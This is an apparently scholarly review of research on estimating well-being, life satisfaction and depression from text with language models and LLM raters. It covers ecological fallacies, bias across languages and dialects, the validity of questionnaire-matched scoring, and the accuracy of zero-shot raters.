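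Part of the difference arises because averaging reduces noise, but even a perfect county score could predict little about individuals. A program that ignored what people write and gave everyone their county's true average life satisfaction would have a correlation of 1 across counties. If differences between counties made up 3% of the variation in people's life satisfaction (an invented figure), its correlation across individuals would be √0.03, or about 0.17. The other 97% of the variation would be between people in the same county, whom the program couldn't tell apart.

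The direction of a relationship can also differ between individuals and counties. In every county, people who write "love" more often might be slightly happier than their neighbours, while poorer counties use the word more overall. Jaidka and colleagues warn that religious and social words may be associated with low well-being across counties even though religion and social contact tend to be good for individuals. Inferring facts about people from correlations between groups is called the ecological fallacy. A county-level correlation of 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that a model could identify the happier of two chatbot users.

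### Countries and languages

Differences in language and in what people consider proper to say in public also affect comparisons between countries. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared an index based on about 10 billion tweets with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. Language models had classified the tweets by what they expressed, including happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety. The latent correlation for well-being was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with no relationship. For religious belief, the correlation was 0.58, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.77.

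The five tweet measures agreed with one another almost perfectly, but this is little evidence that they are accurate. If people in one country complain more in public without having lower well-being, all five measures will shift together.

Iacus and colleagues offer a milder explanation, that the two sources cover different things. The tweet index includes anxiety and depression, while the survey measure includes how much control people feel they have over their lives. This probably explains only part of the gap. The tweet index is statistically almost identical to its happiness component, and the survey measure mostly reflects life satisfaction, which should be fairly closely related to happiness. The estimate is also fragile because it comes from only 30 countries, and leaving out Greece alone raises it to 0.41.

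Where the survey and the language-based estimate disagree, the survey may be wrong. Translators may have changed the meaning of a question, and people in different countries may use the numbers on a scale differently. Iacus and colleagues point out that national averages can't separate these problems from real differences in well-being. Separating them would require texts and questionnaire answers from the same individuals in each country.

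*Does 'well-being' translate on Twitter?* (Smith, Giorgi and colleagues, 2016) tested whether models that infer well-being from tweets work across English and Spanish. Raters judged 5,000 English tweets from the United States and 5,100 Spanish tweets from Spain on the parts of PERMA, and the researchers trained a separate model for each language. Each model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.36 on average. Accuracy fell substantially when they used machine translation to apply a model to the other language, and correcting the translations of the most important words by hand barely helped. Of the correctly translated words from the English model, 81% were not among the Spanish model's top words. Religious words such as "blessed" were strong signs of well-being in the American tweets but not in the Spanish ones, where laughter was a strong sign of positive emotion.

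Modern language models can read English and Chinese without a translated word list, but they may apply different standards in each. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B mental health material with the same meaning in both languages. The models' answers showed more stigma towards mental illness in Chinese, and the language of the prompt also affected how they classified the severity of depression. The study didn't test well-being scores, but a model that grades the same symptoms differently in two languages could easily grade the same description of a good life differently too.

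### Dialect and race

Similar problems occur within one language. African American Vernacular English has its own consistent grammar, which uses "be", for example, for things that happen regularly. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-detection programs on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. For those tweets, they treated the judgements of African American raters who speak the dialect as correct.

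The four most accurate programs all falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect tweets as in the others. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the false alarm rate was 60% for the dialect tweets and 25% for the others. GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets. One reason is that the programs responded more strongly than the African American raters did to profanity, which speakers of the dialect often use just for emphasis.

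Errors of this size could badly distort a comparison between neighbourhoods. Suppose that 10% of tweets are angry in each of two places, and that SpanEmo detects all of them. It would label about 33% of tweets as angry in a place where its false alarm rate was 25%, and 64% where the rate was 60%. In the full set of 2.7 million tweets, predicted anger rose with the share of Black residents in a neighbourhood (r = 0.27). The exact error rates are uncertain because only three of the raters spoke the dialect, but later work found a bias in the same direction. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All of them rated texts in the dialect as more likely to express anger than texts in standard American English, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine of the models.

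Language-based estimates of depression can be much less accurate for one racial group than another. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each half. The scores from a model trained on White users' posts correlated at 0.39 with White users' answers to a depression questionnaire, but at only 0.13 with Black users' answers. The scores therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in White users' answers and 2% in Black users' answers. If a program rated every speaker of a dialect two points too low, a developer who knew this could add the two points back, but that kind of correction doesn't help when the scores contain hardly any information about a group.

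Training on Black users' posts did not fix the problem. The resulting model again reached only 0.13 for Black users, compared with 0.20 for White users. Some well-known signs of depression did not appear among Black users. For example, White users with more severe depression wrote "I" and "me" more often, but Black users with more severe depression did not.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the explanation is that Facebook posts are public. Many people consider mental illness taboo, and Black people who also face racism may prefer to discuss it in private. If De Freitas is right, private messages to an AI assistant might be more informative than public posts, but a developer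 would have to check this for each group.

### Predicting satisfaction from a description

A language model can also estimate people's life satisfaction without reading anything they wrote. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) turned the World Values Survey answers of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries into written profiles. Each profile included facts such as the person's age, education, income, health and country, along with some of their attitudes. Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini then predicted how satisfied each person was. All four models are much weaker than current ones.

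Because the models read descriptions rather than people's own words, the study shows the models' assumptions about who is satisfied with life, not how well they interpret writing. Those assumptions could also affect the score for a real message, particularly a short one that gives little information about the writer.

On a ten-point scale, the predictions were off by an average of 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, and 1.80 for Gemma, the least accurate. Ordinary regression on the same facts was off by 1.37, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to the real answers of 80% of the sample, while the language models were given none. The prompt also asked for a score from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1.

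The errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, the group that governments and charities most want to find. Three of the four models did worst in Ethiopia, and the fourth, Gemma, did worst in Mexico. In general, relying on the facts in the profiles led the models to make larger errors in countries that were poorer, more unequal or less connected to the internet.

The predictions also varied too little. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives a standard deviation of 2.28 for people's real answers and between 1.07 and 1.36 for the models' predictions. Some narrowing is expected, because a good predictor with limited information should stay closer to the average than the truth does. But this doesn't justify the small differences the models predicted between countries. After adjustment for personal characteristics,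 average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models placed most countries within half a point of the United States. An ideal predictor would have reproduced the survey's differences, because every profile named the country and each country's average covers a thousand people and so contains little noise.

Naming the country can introduce other errors. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used the European Social Survey and found that, for some questions, the ranking of countries based on a model's simulated answers was backwards.

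Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and a sense of freedom. Income matters more for life satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted almost the same effect everywhere. The researchers suspected that the models were relying on which ideas go together in text, where education often symbolizes success. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then added one of seven statements to each profile. Two came from the papers, and the other five fell between those two in meaning, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

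For GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA, predicted satisfaction changed gradually from one end of the series to the other, although the papers contained no claims about the statements in between. Reversing the claims in the papers reversed the slope, and papers on unrelated topics produced no slope. Claude's predictions changed so little that the effect could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that the other three models extend a claim to things that sound similar. This can be reasonable, since a person with no other information might do the same. The experiment doesn't prove that extending claims in this way caused the errors about education and income.

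The researchers also tried to correct one of the largest errors. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans or more so, when they were much less satisfied. Telling the model that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries lowered all four predictions, but not enough. It also changed the predictions for countries outside the region, including those in Latin America. The added information came from surveys, so this kind of correction is possible only for places where surveys have already measured life satisfaction.

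## Scoring people's written answers to questions about their lives

Researchers can get text about well-being by asking people an open question. They then use a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and fit a regression that predicts questionnaire scores from those numbers. The predicted scores agree with questionnaires far better than scores from social media posts do.

In the best-known test, Kjell and colleagues reanalysed answers from 608 Americans whom earlier studies had recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants were asked "Overall in your life, are you satisfied or not?" and a similarly worded question about whether they were in harmony. They answered each question twice, once with ten descriptive words and once with a paragraph, which averaged about 70 words. They then filled in the Satisfaction with Life Scale and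 the five-item Harmony in Life Scale. Satisfaction is about how the life someone has compares with the life they want, while harmony is about how well they feel they fit with the people and things around them.

### From an answer to a score

The language model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT represents each word as a list of 1,024 numbers, called a vector or embedding, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The vector also depends on the surrounding words, so "great" gets different vectors in "I feel great" and "a great personal loss". Researchers usually average the word vectors to get one vector for the whole answer.

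Ridge regression, the method Schwartz and colleagues used on posts, then finds a weight for each number. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the regression had learned this rule:

predicted satisfaction = 4 + 2 × first number − 1 × second number.

An answer with the vector (0.8, 0.1) would score 4 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 5.5 on the scale from 1 to 7. The real rule works the same way but applies 1,024 weights to each answer, and nobody can say what any single weight means.

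To test the model on people it had not been fitted to, Kjell and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the scores of the tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different group each time.

| Answers used | r with harmony questionnaire | r with satisfaction questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony, ten words | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Harmony, paragraph | 0.74 | 0.61 |
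| Satisfaction, ten words | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Satisfaction, paragraph | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All four answers | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If life satisfaction varied as much in this sample as among the myPersonality users, a correlation of 0.80 would reduce the typical error from 1.37 points to about 0.82. A program this accurate would pick the more satisfied of two random people about 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on Facebook posts.

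### How close the scores come to the ceiling

Kjell and colleagues concluded that their scores approach the theoretical upper limit, because the correlations are about as high as the questionnaires' reliability. The harmony correlation of 0.85 is slightly higher than every reliability estimate they list for that questionnaire, which range from 0.71 to 0.84. A correlation can exceed the true limit only by chance, so these estimates are probably too low to be that limit.

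One of them, 0.73 for satisfaction, is the average correlation between single items. A total of five items is much more reliable than one item, because errors in the separate answers partly cancel out. The standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives

reliability of the total = 5 × 0.73 / (1 + 4 × 0.73) ≈ 0.93.

A program that captured without error whatever the satisfaction questionnaire measured that day could therefore reach a correlation of √0.93, or about 0.96. The scores agree with the questionnaire about as well as two sets of questionnaire answers given some weeks apart agree with each other (correlations of 0.82 to 0.84). But those retest correlations are lower partly because people's satisfaction changes between sessions, whereas the participants here wrote their answers and filled in the questionnaires in a single session. The scores leave about a third of the variation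 in life satisfaction unexplained, and only a small part of that is random noise in the items.

### Telling satisfaction from harmony

The two questionnaires correlated at 0.85, so most people who are satisfied also feel in harmony. The two scores predicted from text correlated at 0.96. Some increase is expected, because noise lowers the correlation between the questionnaires and prediction removes part of that noise. However, correcting the 0.85 for unreliability gives about 0.91, so the text-based scores still separate satisfaction from harmony less well than the questionnaires do.

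Used alone, answers about harmony predicted scores on the harmony questionnaire significantly better than scores on the satisfaction questionnaire. But answers about satisfaction did not predict satisfaction scores significantly better than harmony scores, and with ten words both correlations were 0.75.

Kjell and colleagues also trained a model to predict the difference between each person's two questionnaire scores, and its predictions correlated 0.34 with the actual differences. Such differences are hard to predict because subtracting one score from a closely related one removes most of what they share and keeps the noise of both. The figures above imply that the difference has a reliability of roughly 0.57, so even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.75. The answers contain some information about how a person's two scores differ, but the model reached less than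 half of the possible correlation.

*Computational Language Assessments of Harmony in Life* (Kjell, Daukantaitė and Sikström, 2021) reports that language-based scores for harmony and satisfaction were only moderately correlated, while the rating scales were strongly correlated. Noise can lower a correlation just as a real distinction can, so this result alone doesn't settle which method separates the two constructs better.

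### Weaker results for autonomy

*Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-being through Language-based Assessment* (Mesquiti, Cosme and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to autonomy, one of Ryff's six dimensions. In three studies, people spoke or wrote about their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, and also completed questionnaires. The scores predicted from their language correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.16 to 0.63, below the 0.72 to 0.85 of previous work. Autonomy was consistently harder to predict than satisfaction.

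A later version of the paper, *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, compared BERT with GPT-4, which reached correlations of 0.75 for satisfaction and 0.49 for autonomy. The answers about satisfaction therefore contained information that the BERT models had missed, which at least partly explains the low correlations. For autonomy, GPT-4 improved only modestly on BERT. People who described their satisfaction tended to mention positive emotions and other people, whereas their descriptions of autonomy had less in common. A regression learns from wording that recurs across people, so it has less to learn from when their descriptions differ. The low reliability of short Ryff scales may also reduce the correlation for autonomy.

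These results make 0.80 look like a good case rather than a typical one.

### Why answers are easier to score than posts

The wording of the question explains much of the gap. The Satisfaction with Life Scale contains the statement "I am satisfied with my life", and Kjell and colleagues asked people whether they were satisfied overall. Someone who replies "Yes, very satisfied" has nearly answered that item. When a Facebook user writes about a barbecue, a program has to infer their satisfaction from whatever link exists between being satisfied and writing about barbecues.

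People answering a researcher want to be understood, so they state their judgement, give reasons and leave out irrelevant events. Ten words that people chose for this purpose predicted their satisfaction with a correlation of 0.75, whereas Chen and colleagues reached only 0.36 with at least 30 status updates per person.

The answer and the questionnaire also come from the same moment, though for life satisfaction this is probably the smallest of the three advantages. The questionnaire's retest correlation after a month is 0.84. If the text reflects lasting and temporary satisfaction in the same proportions as the questionnaire, a month's delay between the two would lower their correlation from 0.80 to about 0.72.

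Better language models matter mainly for longer answers. When Kjell and colleagues used an older method that ignores context, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.46 for paragraphs about satisfaction, but only from 0.75 to 0.72 for ten-word answers. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) found something similar for depression and worry. When people answered in single words or short phrases, VADER, a word list with a few rules for things like negation, did about as well as the paper's language model. Word lists did badly on Facebook posts, so for short answers most of the improvement over posts seems to come from asking the question.

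### Measuring well-being or paraphrasing a questionnaire

An answer that closely matches a questionnaire is easy to convert into a questionnaire score, but even an almost perfect conversion is not evidence that the questionnaire measures well-being. For example, a scorer can correctly convert "quite satisfied" into a 5 without checking whether the person is quite satisfied.

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, tested how much this matters for depression. They interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one session. The first interview was about each person's life history, including work, relationships, health and plans. In the second, they asked directly about ten points from the diagnostic criteria for depression, and each person's depression score was the number of symptoms they reported. GPT-4 Turbo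 then estimated this score from a transcript of either interview.

The estimates correlated with the score at 0.90 when the model read the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history. The first figure is unsurprising because participants mostly answered yes or no in the symptom interview, so the model could get close to the score by counting the yeses. Li and colleagues call this a mirror evaluation and argue that it tests reliability between raters rather than validity.

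They then compared the estimates with a separate depression questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand. The advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history. The interview's depression score correlated with the questionnaire at only 0.58, so a program that reproduced that score exactly would have done little better. With 110 people, each of these correlations is uncertain by about 0.13 either way, and a rank-based comparison slightly favoured the symptom interview. Still, the fall from 0.90 to 0.53 is too large to be sampling error.

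The study by Kjell and colleagues is a milder case, because people wrote their answers before seeing the questionnaires and the scores did not come from the answers. But the question and the scale are so alike that the correlation of 0.80 mostly shows that people describe their satisfaction consistently in words and in numbers. Luongo and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, because similarity to a questionnaire was enough to predict much of a questionnaire score. They calculated whether an answer was closer in meaning to questionnaire items describing low symptoms or to items describing high symptoms, without fitting anything to people's scores. For depression, the correlation with a questionnaire reached 0.81 for short phrases, after correction for noise in the questionnaire. It was 0.59 for paragraphs scored whole and 0.79 for paragraphs scored by averaging the scores of their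 sentences.

If a person's honest written answer to "are you satisfied?" is good evidence of their life satisfaction, a score that accurately reflects that answer is good evidence too, and the text also gives the person's reasons. But the score has the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

### What happens when the question doesn't match

Some people tend to avoid the ends of rating scales. Habits like this could raise the correlation between any two questionnaires that use rating scales, including a well-being scale and a personality test.

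In *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, Hobbs and Ong (2023) looked for this effect in Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a long-running national study that had asked people, "What do you do to make life go well?" For each of 1,044 respondents, a language model estimated the probabilities that the answer was about "thriving", "struggling" or "suffering". The well-being score was the probability of "thriving" minus the other two. Hobbs and Ong did not train the model on questionnaires because it might also have learned people's rating habits.

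Multiple-choice measures of well-being were much more closely related to self-rated personality than the text score was. The text score was significantly related to 1% of 1,916 self-ratings, compared with 26% to 47% for the multiple-choice measures. But all the measures had broadly similar relationships with circumstances and behaviour, such as wealth, marriage, smoking and exercise, and with the risk of dying in the following years. Hobbs and Ong conclude that personality appears to matter more for well-being than circumstances do partly because people rate their personality and their well-being in the same format.

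Noise in the text score would also weaken its correlations with self-ratings, and the score was noisy: its agreement with human coders was only 0.39, compared with 0.58 between the coders themselves. The strict significance threshold then exaggerates the contrast by treating modest correlations as if they were zero. But noise should have weakened the links with circumstances and mortality by the same proportion, and it did not. The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Asking what people do to make life go well encourages them to mention exercise or work, which could strengthen the link with circumstances even if the answers contain little information about how well their lives are going.

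Hobbs and Ong also trained models to predict the multiple-choice scores from the same answers, and the best reached a correlation of 0.33. That is about what researchers get from Facebook posts, even though the MIDUS participants were answering a question about their lives. The comparison with Kjell and colleagues isn't exact, because the MIDUS models used simpler features and many participants had completed the questionnaires on another occasion. Even so, it suggests that soliciting text isn't enough to get a high correlation, and that people have to be asked for the same judgement in the written question as in the questionnaire.

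The higher correlation limits how much rating habits can explain. If text accounts for 64% of the variation in life satisfaction scores, habits that affect only numerical scales can account for at most 36%, and some of that is random error. Exaggeration that affects both words and numbers could have a larger effect, since comparing the two would not reveal it.

### Testing the scores without questionnaires

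A better test is whether the scores detect or predict something outside the questionnaires. In the 2021 study of harmony, which Kjell and colleagues cite, language-based harmony scores correlated at 0.18 with cooperation in an economic game, while the harmony rating scale showed no significant correlation. The effect is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in cooperation, but a program that merely reproduced the rating scale would not have found it.

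In *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states*, Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues (2024) asked 297 people to write stories about depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, and 434 others to describe each story from its author's perspective. A program identified the assigned state from descriptive words 64% of the time and from rating scales 44% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Words have an advantage here because people can use them to name a story's subject, which is different from showing how strongly someone feels.

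An experiment can go further by changing how people feel. In *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a church, a shopping mall or a park. Of the participants, 739 watched a video of their assigned place and 153 visited it in Malmö, Sweden. Before and after, participants described their feelings in five short phrases and rated 20 emotions on a standard questionnaire. The researchers then used models to identify the place from either the phrases or the ratings, and measured accuracy with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

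For new people who had watched videos, the best models performed nearly the same with phrases (AUC 0.74) as with ratings (0.72). For those who had visited in person, the same models scored 0.67 and 0.39, so the ratings model did worse than guessing. Removing words connected with the places, which could have revealed the place without revealing any feelings, lowered the AUC only to 0.65 at worst.

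When each method was reduced to a single score, the pleasantness of the phrases separated the park and mall groups by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for the emotion ratings. The questionnaire may explain part of this difference, because it includes energetic states such as "inspired" and "nervous" but has no item for feeling calm, which is probably what a park changes most. The experiment is good evidence that written answers can detect changes in current feelings. It did not test life satisfaction, which a few minutes in a park should barely affect.

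Much of the favourable evidence comes from researchers at Lund University and their collaborators, so tests by other teams are particularly valuable. *The Language-Based Assessment Model Library* (Nilsson, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) makes such tests easier. Researchers can use the library, L-BAM, to find trained models for satisfaction, harmony, depression and other constructs, and apply them to new text with a package for the statistical software R. But a model trained on answers to a direct question may not work on other writing. Before using the satisfaction model to score diaries, researchers would need to have a sample of diarists complete the questionnaire and check whether the model's scores still agree with the questionnaire scores.

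## Large language models as raters of well-being

A researcher who has no questionnaire scores to train a program on can ask a large language model to score a text. A model used this way is called an LLM rater. The researcher writes a prompt that includes the text, a rubric explaining what to judge and what each score means, and the form the answer should take. Researchers call the method zero-shot because the prompt includes no scored examples. It takes little technical skill, and a researcher can score something else by changing a few lines of the rubric.

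### From a prompt to a score

A prompt for the relationships part of PERMA might look like this:

> Read the message below and estimate how loved and supported its writer feels. Answer with a whole number from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), where 5 means the signs are mixed. Judge the writer's own feelings, not how kind other people seem. Quote the words you relied on. If the message contains too little evidence, answer "cannot tell".

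Suppose the message is: "My sister rang again to check I'd eaten, third time this week. I said I was fine and went back to bed." One careful rater might answer 8, because a person whose sister calls so often probably feels loved. Another might answer 3, because the writer hides how they are and seems to find the calls a nuisance. A third might answer "cannot tell". A longer rubric could settle some disagreements, for example by explaining how to treat help that the writer turns down. But any reader would still have to guess from these two sentences whether the writer feels loved, which the writer knows.

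The *Human Flourishing Geographic Index* has language models rate text as "low", "medium" or "high" because they sort text into categories more reliably than they apply numerical scales, according to *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), which uses the index's data. Categories lose detail, but averaging over many texts recovers some of it.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Averaging several runs removes most of this noise but doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time, which is a reason to average different models instead. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models scored the Big Five personality traits from people's streams of thought and video diaries. The average of the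 models' scores agreed with self-reports better than individual models' scores did.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If all the models are equally accurate,

typical error of the average = typical error of one model × √((1 + (k − 1) × c) / k),

where k is the number of models and c is the correlation between the errors of any two. With six models and unrelated errors, the typical error falls by 59%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it falls by only 24%, and no number of extra models could reduce it by more than 29%. Models trained on similar text probably share many errors. For example, all 19 models in the study of dialect described earlier leaned towards hearing anger in African American Vernacular English, and averaging them would have preserved that bias.

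### Twelve models and a minute of speech

*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) is the most direct test of LLM raters on a well-being questionnaire. During the COVID-19 lockdown, 111 people in Scotland recorded themselves describing a typical day and completed the 18-item version of Ryff's questionnaire. The recordings averaged 72 seconds and about 150 words. The researchers used transcripts typed by people because the best speech recognition program they tried had a word error rate of about 9%.

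Loweimi and colleagues then gave each transcript to twelve models, prompting them to act as an expert clinical psychologist, score each of Ryff's six dimensions from 3 to 21, and give keywords and short excerpts as evidence. The six scores add up to a total between 18 and 126. The researchers report correlations only for this total, so we can't tell from their results whether the models distinguish, for example, purpose in life from self-acceptance. The table shows six of the twelve models.

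| Source of the scores | Average total | Standard deviation | r with people's own totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 91.7 | 16.8 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 16.4 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 79.3 | 25.1 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.4 | 14.9 | 0.40 |
| QwQ 32B | 86.2 | 13.8 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.4 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.9 | 11.2 | 0.21 |

The best correlation, 0.44, is higher than the 0.33 that trained models reached with Facebook posts, though the questionnaires differ. It is far below the 0.80 that Kjell and colleagues reached by asking people directly about their satisfaction and harmony. The sample had 111 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the best correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.58, and the ranking of the better models could easily change in another sample. All twelve models are small or old by current standards.

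The raw scores are much less useful than the correlations suggest. Llama 3.3 70B rated people almost 14 points too low on average, and its scores were typically off by about 22 points. Assigning everyone the true average of 91.7 would have given a typical error of only 17 points. Fitting a line to convert the model's scores into questionnaire scores would reduce its typical error to about 15 points, but this requires questionnaire answers, which the zero-shot method was supposed to make unnecessary.

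The model DeepSeek-Llama 70B appears to have the highest rank correlation, at 0.50. Loweimi and colleagues point out that this isn't statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.50 among 111 people would be highly significant. The model probably returned usable scores for only three people. Totals of 53, 90 and 103 would give exactly the mean, median, range and standard deviation that the researchers report for it, and a sample of three would give exactly their significance levels.

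Loweimi and colleagues also report a rank correlation of up to 0.8 for most of the data and take it as a sign of what the models can do when a recording contains enough information. However, they selected this data by dropping the recordings with the largest model errors, which would make any method look good. If two sets of scores were unrelated but had the same average and spread, discarding the quarter of people on whom they disagreed most would produce a correlation of about 0.46. Starting from 0.41, Llama 3.3's rank correlation, the same procedure gives about 0.73. To test their explanation, the researchers would have had to select recordings by length or content, without looking at the errors.

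### Scoring posts as a clinician would

In other projects, the model has to match a trained reader's judgement of a text. The largest comparison of this kind was the 2025 competition of CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as posts from mental health forums on Reddit, arranged in timelines that each followed one user. Teams developed their systems on 30 timelines with 343 posts. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) reports that 199 of these posts had annotations. The organisers tested the systems on 94 posts from ten other users.

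Two master's students in clinical psychology scored the posts from 1 to 10 for how well the writer was functioning socially, at work and psychologically, taking earlier posts into account. Their scores correlated at 0.79 on the 23 posts that both rated. Nobody asked the Reddit users about their own well-being, so a system that predicted the scores perfectly would reproduce the students' impressions, including any mistakes.

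Fourteen teams entered at least one of the competition's tasks. The table gives typical errors in points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that the organisers report.

| System | All posts | Posts scored 7 to 10 | Posts scored 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry (weighted average of several language models) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| BERT, trained on the scored posts | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
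| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot, one post | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot, with four earlier posts | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Answering 7 every time | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The zero-shot rater beat a constant guess but did worse than BERT, a much smaller and older model trained on a few hundred scored posts. The winning entry again combined several models. It was least accurate for the writers who were doing worst, the people a mental health service would most want to find. Another team, BLUE, had a typical error of only 1.2 points on those writers' posts but came fifth overall. The organisers did not allow teams to send posts to outside companies, to protect the users' privacy, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models.

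### Detecting change in one person

A rater's ability to notice when one person gets better or worse needs a separate test. In the CLPsych data, the students' scores changed by an average of only 0.91 points from one post to the next. If the winning system's errors on two posts were unrelated, its estimate of the change between them would typically be off by about 2 points. Errors that stay the same for one person would cancel out, so the true figure could be lower. The 2026 competition included a separate task on change, in which systems had to find sudden switches in well-being and gradual escalations of mood (*CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, 2026).

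*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings with people's own reports. Every day for at least two weeks, 108 adults recorded a one-minute video about the day's most significant event and answered 81 questions about their symptoms and behaviour over the past 24 hours. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts from 0 to 100 for five broad kinds of psychological problem, such as negative emotion and detachment from others. The researchers then averaged the models' scores.

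Across people, these averages correlated at 0.42 with self-reports, which is about how well self-reports of such problems agree with the judgements of friends, relatives and clinicians. Within one person, the day-to-day correlation was 0.28, so the scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in how that person was doing. The correlation was highest for negative emotion, at 0.43.

The scores also had some discriminant validity, since each agreed most closely with the self-report of the same problem. The negative emotion scores correlated at 0.54 with clinical interviewers' ratings, but the scores for antagonism and rigid self-control had no clear relationship with the interviewers' ratings. Self-reports of those two problems had no clear relationship with the ratings either, so the diaries may not be the reason.

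All of this evidence concerns symptoms. Someone with few symptoms may still find little meaning in life, and no comparable study has shown that LLM raters can track meaning or life satisfaction from day to day.

### Classifying billions of tweets

*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to whole populations by classifying 2.6 billion tweets posted in the United States between 2013 and 2023. The prompt listed 46 aspects of flourishing, from happiness and purpose to financial worry and belief in God. For each tweet, the model picked the aspects that applied and labelled them low, medium or high. "Low" means the opposite of the aspect, so low happiness means sadness.

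Low counts as −1, medium as +0.5 and high as +1, and a county's score is the average over the tweets that express the aspect. If 60 tweets in a county are high in happiness, 20 medium and 20 low, the score is (60 + 10 − 20) / 100 = 0.5. *Feeling Left Behind?* describes "medium" as including ambiguous expressions, so unclear tweets count as positive. The score also doesn't reflect how often people mention the aspect. A county whose only relevant tweets were ten rated high would score 1, even if its residents wrote thousands of other tweets. The researchers publish the share of relevant tweets separately.

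Iacus and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, because a large commercial model would have been too slow and expensive for so many tweets. Before further training, it got only 29% of labels right. The training data came from tweets that several models had labelled, with 12 human coders rejecting the wrong labels. After training on about half of the 4,581 checked tweets, the small model's accuracy was 76% on the other half. The final version, trained on nearly all of them, reached 88%, but was tested on only the remaining 90 or so. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the coders judged labels that models had suggested instead of labelling the tweets themselves.

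One of the training examples is a tweet by someone who expects not to sleep for the rest of the week. The approved answer marks it low in happiness, vitality, life satisfaction, optimism, hope and a sense of belonging to society. The tweet may well suggest unhappiness, but it contains no evidence about belonging or life as a whole. A model trained on such examples will tend to raise or lower many scores together. This could help explain why the index's measures of happiness, life satisfaction and depression rank countries almost identically.

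The researchers then compared the index's happiness score with an existing index of positive and negative sentiment. The two correlated at 0.62, though both came from the same tweets. In a harder test, they compared the index with county figures on the share of adults who had at least 14 days of poor mental health in the past month. Those figures were higher in rural counties, but the index showed less depression there.

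Iacus and colleagues attribute the reversal to stigma and poorer internet access, which may keep rural people from writing about distress. After they adjusted for the year and how rural a county was, depression in tweets rose with distress in the health data. They conclude that the index measures how readily people express something in public rather than how common it is. This reading is sensible, but it means that users of the index need other data to tell whether people in a county with cheerful tweets are happy or just reticent.

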